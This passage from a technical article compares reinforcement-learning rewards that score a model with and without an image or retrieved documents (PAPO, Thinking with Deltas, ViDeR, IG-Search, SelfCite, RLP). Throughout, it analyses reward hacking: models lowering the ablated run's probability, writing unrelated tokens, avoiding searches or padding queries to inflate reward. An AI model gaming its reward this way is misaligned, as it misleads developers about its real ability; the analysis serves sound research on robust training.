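The evidence is better for small models. PAPO scored 2.0 points higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.5 points higher on Qwen3-VL-2B. The PAPO and GRPO runs differed only in the perception term, and neither used entropy penalties. Each method was trained only once per model, but neither gain depends on a collapsed baseline.

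### Rewarding stability as well as sensitivity

A model can also increase PAPO's perception term by becoming sensitive to any change in the picture, including changes that don't matter. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, address this by adding a third run, in which the model receives the picture with random noise. They reward a large difference between the full and masked runs and penalise a difference between the full and noisy runs:

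$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_s\,\mathrm{KL}(P, Q_{\text{mask}}) - \lambda_r\,\mathrm{KL}(P, Q_{\text{noise}}) - \lambda_e\big[H(Q_{\text{mask}}) + H(Q_{\text{noise}})\big]$$

The weights are 0.01 for sensitivity and stability and 0.05 for the entropy penalties. PRPO uses a similar subtraction to give brittle tokens less weight, but this method includes the subtraction in the objective the model is trained to maximise.

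Subtracting the effect of noise doesn't rule out update B. The model could give "25" a probability of 0.60 with both the clean and the noisy diagram, and lower that probability only with the masked one. The sensitivity term would then rise while the stability term stayed at zero. Only the entropy penalty on the masked run might counteract this.

The noise must also be harmless, which depends on the picture. Before training, noise lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks only from 42.9% to 42.7%, while masking lowered it to 27.5%. But accuracy on Geometry3K fell by 3.3 points with noise, perhaps because some labels became hard to read. If noise hides a label, the stability term rewards the model for still predicting the same number, which encourages guessing. For medical images, where small details matter, Gao and colleagues found that milder noise and masking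 worked better.

They report these averages for the 7B model over six mathematics and four medical benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.4% |
| GRPO with the sensitivity term | 68.1% |
| GRPO with the stability term | 67.0% |
| GRPO with both terms | 69.7% |

The separate contributions of the two terms are uncertain. Their gains add up exactly, which suggests that they do different things. However, another table in the same paper lists identical mathematics scores for strong masking, strong noise and the full method, so it's unclear which runs used one term and which used both.

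Gao and colleagues also tested how well trained models do without the picture. GRPO's average on the mathematics benchmarks fell only from 62.0% to 58.3%, and DAPO's rose from 55.8% to 56.3%. They conclude that such training produces "blind reasoners". The GRPO result is good evidence that many of these questions don't require the picture. The DAPO result is less reliable, because five of its six scores with the picture match those of PAPO's collapsed DAPO run. Gao and colleagues say they retrained the baselines, but a collapsed model would be a poor guide to how DAPO normally performs. They report this test only for GRPO and DAPO, so it doesn't show whether their own method reduces the problem.

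### A reward without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, ViDeR, adapts a model to a new task using questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and the basic reward for a response is the share of responses that reach the same final answer. Responses with the same final answer therefore get the same basic reward, whether the model described the picture in detail or guessed, so ViDeR adds a bonus for relying on the picture.

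It blacks out the regions to which the response's reasoning paid most attention, then rescores the reasoning. With *g* as a token's log-probability gap, the token's score is

$$s = \frac{P(y)}{\max_v P(v)} \cdot \frac{\max(g, 0)}{1 + \max(g, 0)}$$

The second fraction approaches 1 for very large gaps, so no token can dominate. A gap of 1.10 nats gives 0.52 and a gap of 4.61 gives only 0.82. The first fraction is 1 if the token was the model's most likely choice and close to zero if it was an odd one, so the model gains little from writing strange words. The response's score *S* is the average over its reasoning tokens, with more weight on those that attended to the blacked-out regions. If *f* is the share of responses with the same answer, the reward is

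$$R = f\,(1 + S)$$

Suppose ten of 16 responses answer C and six answer B. These scores are invented:

| Response | Share with the same answer | *S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, hardly using the picture | 0.625 | 0.04 | 0.650 |
| C, using the picture | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.875 |
| B, relying heavily on the picture | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.675 |

The response that answers B gets a higher reward than one that answers C without using the picture much. *S* is always below 1, so the bonus can't double the reward, and an answer with less than half the votes of another can't get a higher reward than it.

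ViDeR also uses the score more cautiously than PAPO. It computes the gap with the model that wrote the responses, then treats the reward as a fixed number while updating the model. The update makes high-reward responses more likely but doesn't directly lower their likelihood when the picture is blacked out. That likelihood could still fall as a side effect, because the same network processes both the original and blacked-out pictures.

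Zhang and colleagues adapted six small models to each of eight benchmarks, and ViDeR had the highest average accuracy on all six. They also tested the two parts of the reward separately on two models:

| Reward | Qwen3.5-0.8B | InternVL3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.09 | 47.87 |
| Agreement only | 64.25 | 58.97 |
| Reliance on the picture only | 64.28 | 60.92 |
| Both | 65.88 | 62.63 |

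Surprisingly, rewarding reliance alone worked at least as well as rewarding agreement, even though nothing in that reward refers to the answer. But each adaptation made only two passes over 20 questions. That may be too little training for a model to find a harmful way of raising the score, so the result doesn't show that such a reward would stay safe in a run as long as PAPO's.

Training without known answers can't correct a mistake that all the responses share. If they all misread a sign in the same way, the ones that rely most on the misread sign get the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures reliance, not correct perception, and that it doesn't help a model understand the question. An adapted model asked who is depicted in an Iron Man poster may name the character, Tony Stark, when the question is about the actor.

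### Rewarding useful searches

For text, this kind of reward can teach a model to search well. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models that write a search query, read the retrieved documents, summarise them and then search again or answer. An ordinary reward for the final answer gives every query in a response the same credit, even if one query found the answer and another found nothing. If all the responses to a question are wrong, this reward provides almost no training signal.

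IG-Search instead scores the *known correct answer* after each search, and compares the retrieved documents with documents from other questions:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{retrieved documents}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(a^* \mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

Here *a*\* is the known answer, *N* is 3, and each log-probability is an average per answer token. The question and all earlier steps stay the same. In one example, the question is who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the answer is Maximilian Wundt. The answer's average log-probability was −1.82 with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones, so the query scored 1.72 nats. The training algorithm adds the adjusted score only to the advantage of the query's tokens.

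The adjustments are necessary because the raw score can penalize good searches. In one example, the model could already answer that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. A sensible query found a correct document that also mentioned 1887, which made the model slightly less certain and produced a score of −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore set all scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. They also shrink very large scores and keep only a tenth of each negative one.

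They tested these choices on a 3-billion-parameter model and seven question-answering benchmarks. The figures are the average share of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

| Version | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0% |
| No reward for individual searches | 40.3% |
| Negative scores at full strength | 39.1% |
| No correction for query length | 40.8% |
| Empty context in place of random documents | 40.3% |
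| The search engine's least relevant results in place of random documents | 41.4% |

With negative scores at full strength, the model learned to avoid searching, since that avoided the penalty. Without the length correction, every token in a query received the whole bonus, so the model learned to write needlessly long queries, which earned more reward. Both behaviors increased the reward without improving the searches, and each removed most or all of the method's benefit.

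The choice of replacement mattered just as much. A reward that compared the documents with an empty context worked no better than having no search reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length, which changes the score regardless of the documents' content.

The model trained with the full method also searched less on questions that need one fact, averaging 1.3 searches compared with 2.0 for a similar method without this reward. On questions that need several facts, the two methods led to about the same number of searches. The full method's searches also found documents containing the correct answer more often.

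The score can credit a query for an answer that the model wrote from memory. The context with the retrieved documents also contains the model's own summary of them, which may include that answer, while the random contexts contain summaries from other questions. This seems to matter little in practice, because using the same summary in both contexts removes the advantage and led to almost the same accuracy, 42.8%.

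### Rewarding citations and thoughts

*SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model for citing the parts of a document on which its response depends. The reward is high if removing the cited text lowers the response's probability and keeping only that text preserves it. These tests check whether the cited text is necessary and sufficient, respectively. Suppose the response has a log-probability of −2.0 with the whole document, −5.0 without the cited text and −2.5 with the cited text alone. Removing the cited text lowers the log-probability by 3.0 nats, and keeping only that text lowers it by 0.5 nats. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives a score of 2.5 nats.

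Using both tests helps when two sentences in a document state the same fact, since citing one of them passes only the sufficiency test, while citing both passes both tests. Citing the entire document also passes both, so the reward needs some limit on citation length. The reward can also favor citing a sentence that the model misread, since that sentence did contribute to the response.

*RLP* (2025) rewards a model for writing thoughts that help it predict text. The model writes a thought before predicting the next part of an existing text, and the reward is how much the thought increases the log-likelihood of that part compared with predicting it without the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the next word from 0.20 to 0.50, the gain is 0.92 nats. This resembles Toolformer's filter for tool calls, except that *RLP* uses the gain as a reward.

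The same gain could come from a model that still gives the word a probability of 0.20 after a thought but now gives it only 0.08 without one. Any method that compares two runs of a changing model needs a safeguard against this. A thought can also earn a reward for a lucky guess about the next word, even if its reasoning makes no sense.

### Known text and the model's own output

PAPO, *Thinking with Deltas*, ViDeR and *SelfCite* all score text that the model wrote itself. *IG-Search* scores a known answer, and *RLP* scores text that already exists. This makes a large difference when the model misreads something. Suppose it misreads the triangle and answers "20" instead of "25". These probabilities are invented:

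| Text scored | With diagram | Without diagram | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, "20" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| The correct answer, "25" | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 |

When a model misreads the input, scoring its own answer rewards the misreading, while scoring the correct answer penalises it. PAPO and *Thinking with Deltas* also reward correct final answers, which discourages misreading, but their perception terms still apply to wrong responses. In ViDeR, only agreement among responses can discourage misreading.

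Scoring a fixed text also prevents the model from raising the score by changing the scored words. Collapsed PAPO models could do this by writing unrelated tokens. A search model scored on the fixed answer "Maximilian Wundt" can change only its query and what it writes before the answer.

The disadvantage is that someone has to supply the correct text. A known final answer also covers only part of what a model writes, so it doesn't directly show whether a description of a photograph or a step in a proof is right. A document can also make the correct answer more likely without supporting it, for example if the answer is 1889 and the document mentions that year in connection with something else.

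Scoring a known correct answer doesn't by itself prevent update B either, since training can make "25" less likely without the diagram. One remedy is to compute the ablated run with a frozen copy of the starting model. In the first example, "25" would then always have a probability of 0.30 without the diagram, so the gap could widen only if the full run improved, and could never exceed 1.20 nats. But if the model generates the text being scored, it can still raise the score by writing words that are very unlikely under the frozen copy, so this remedy works best with a known text.
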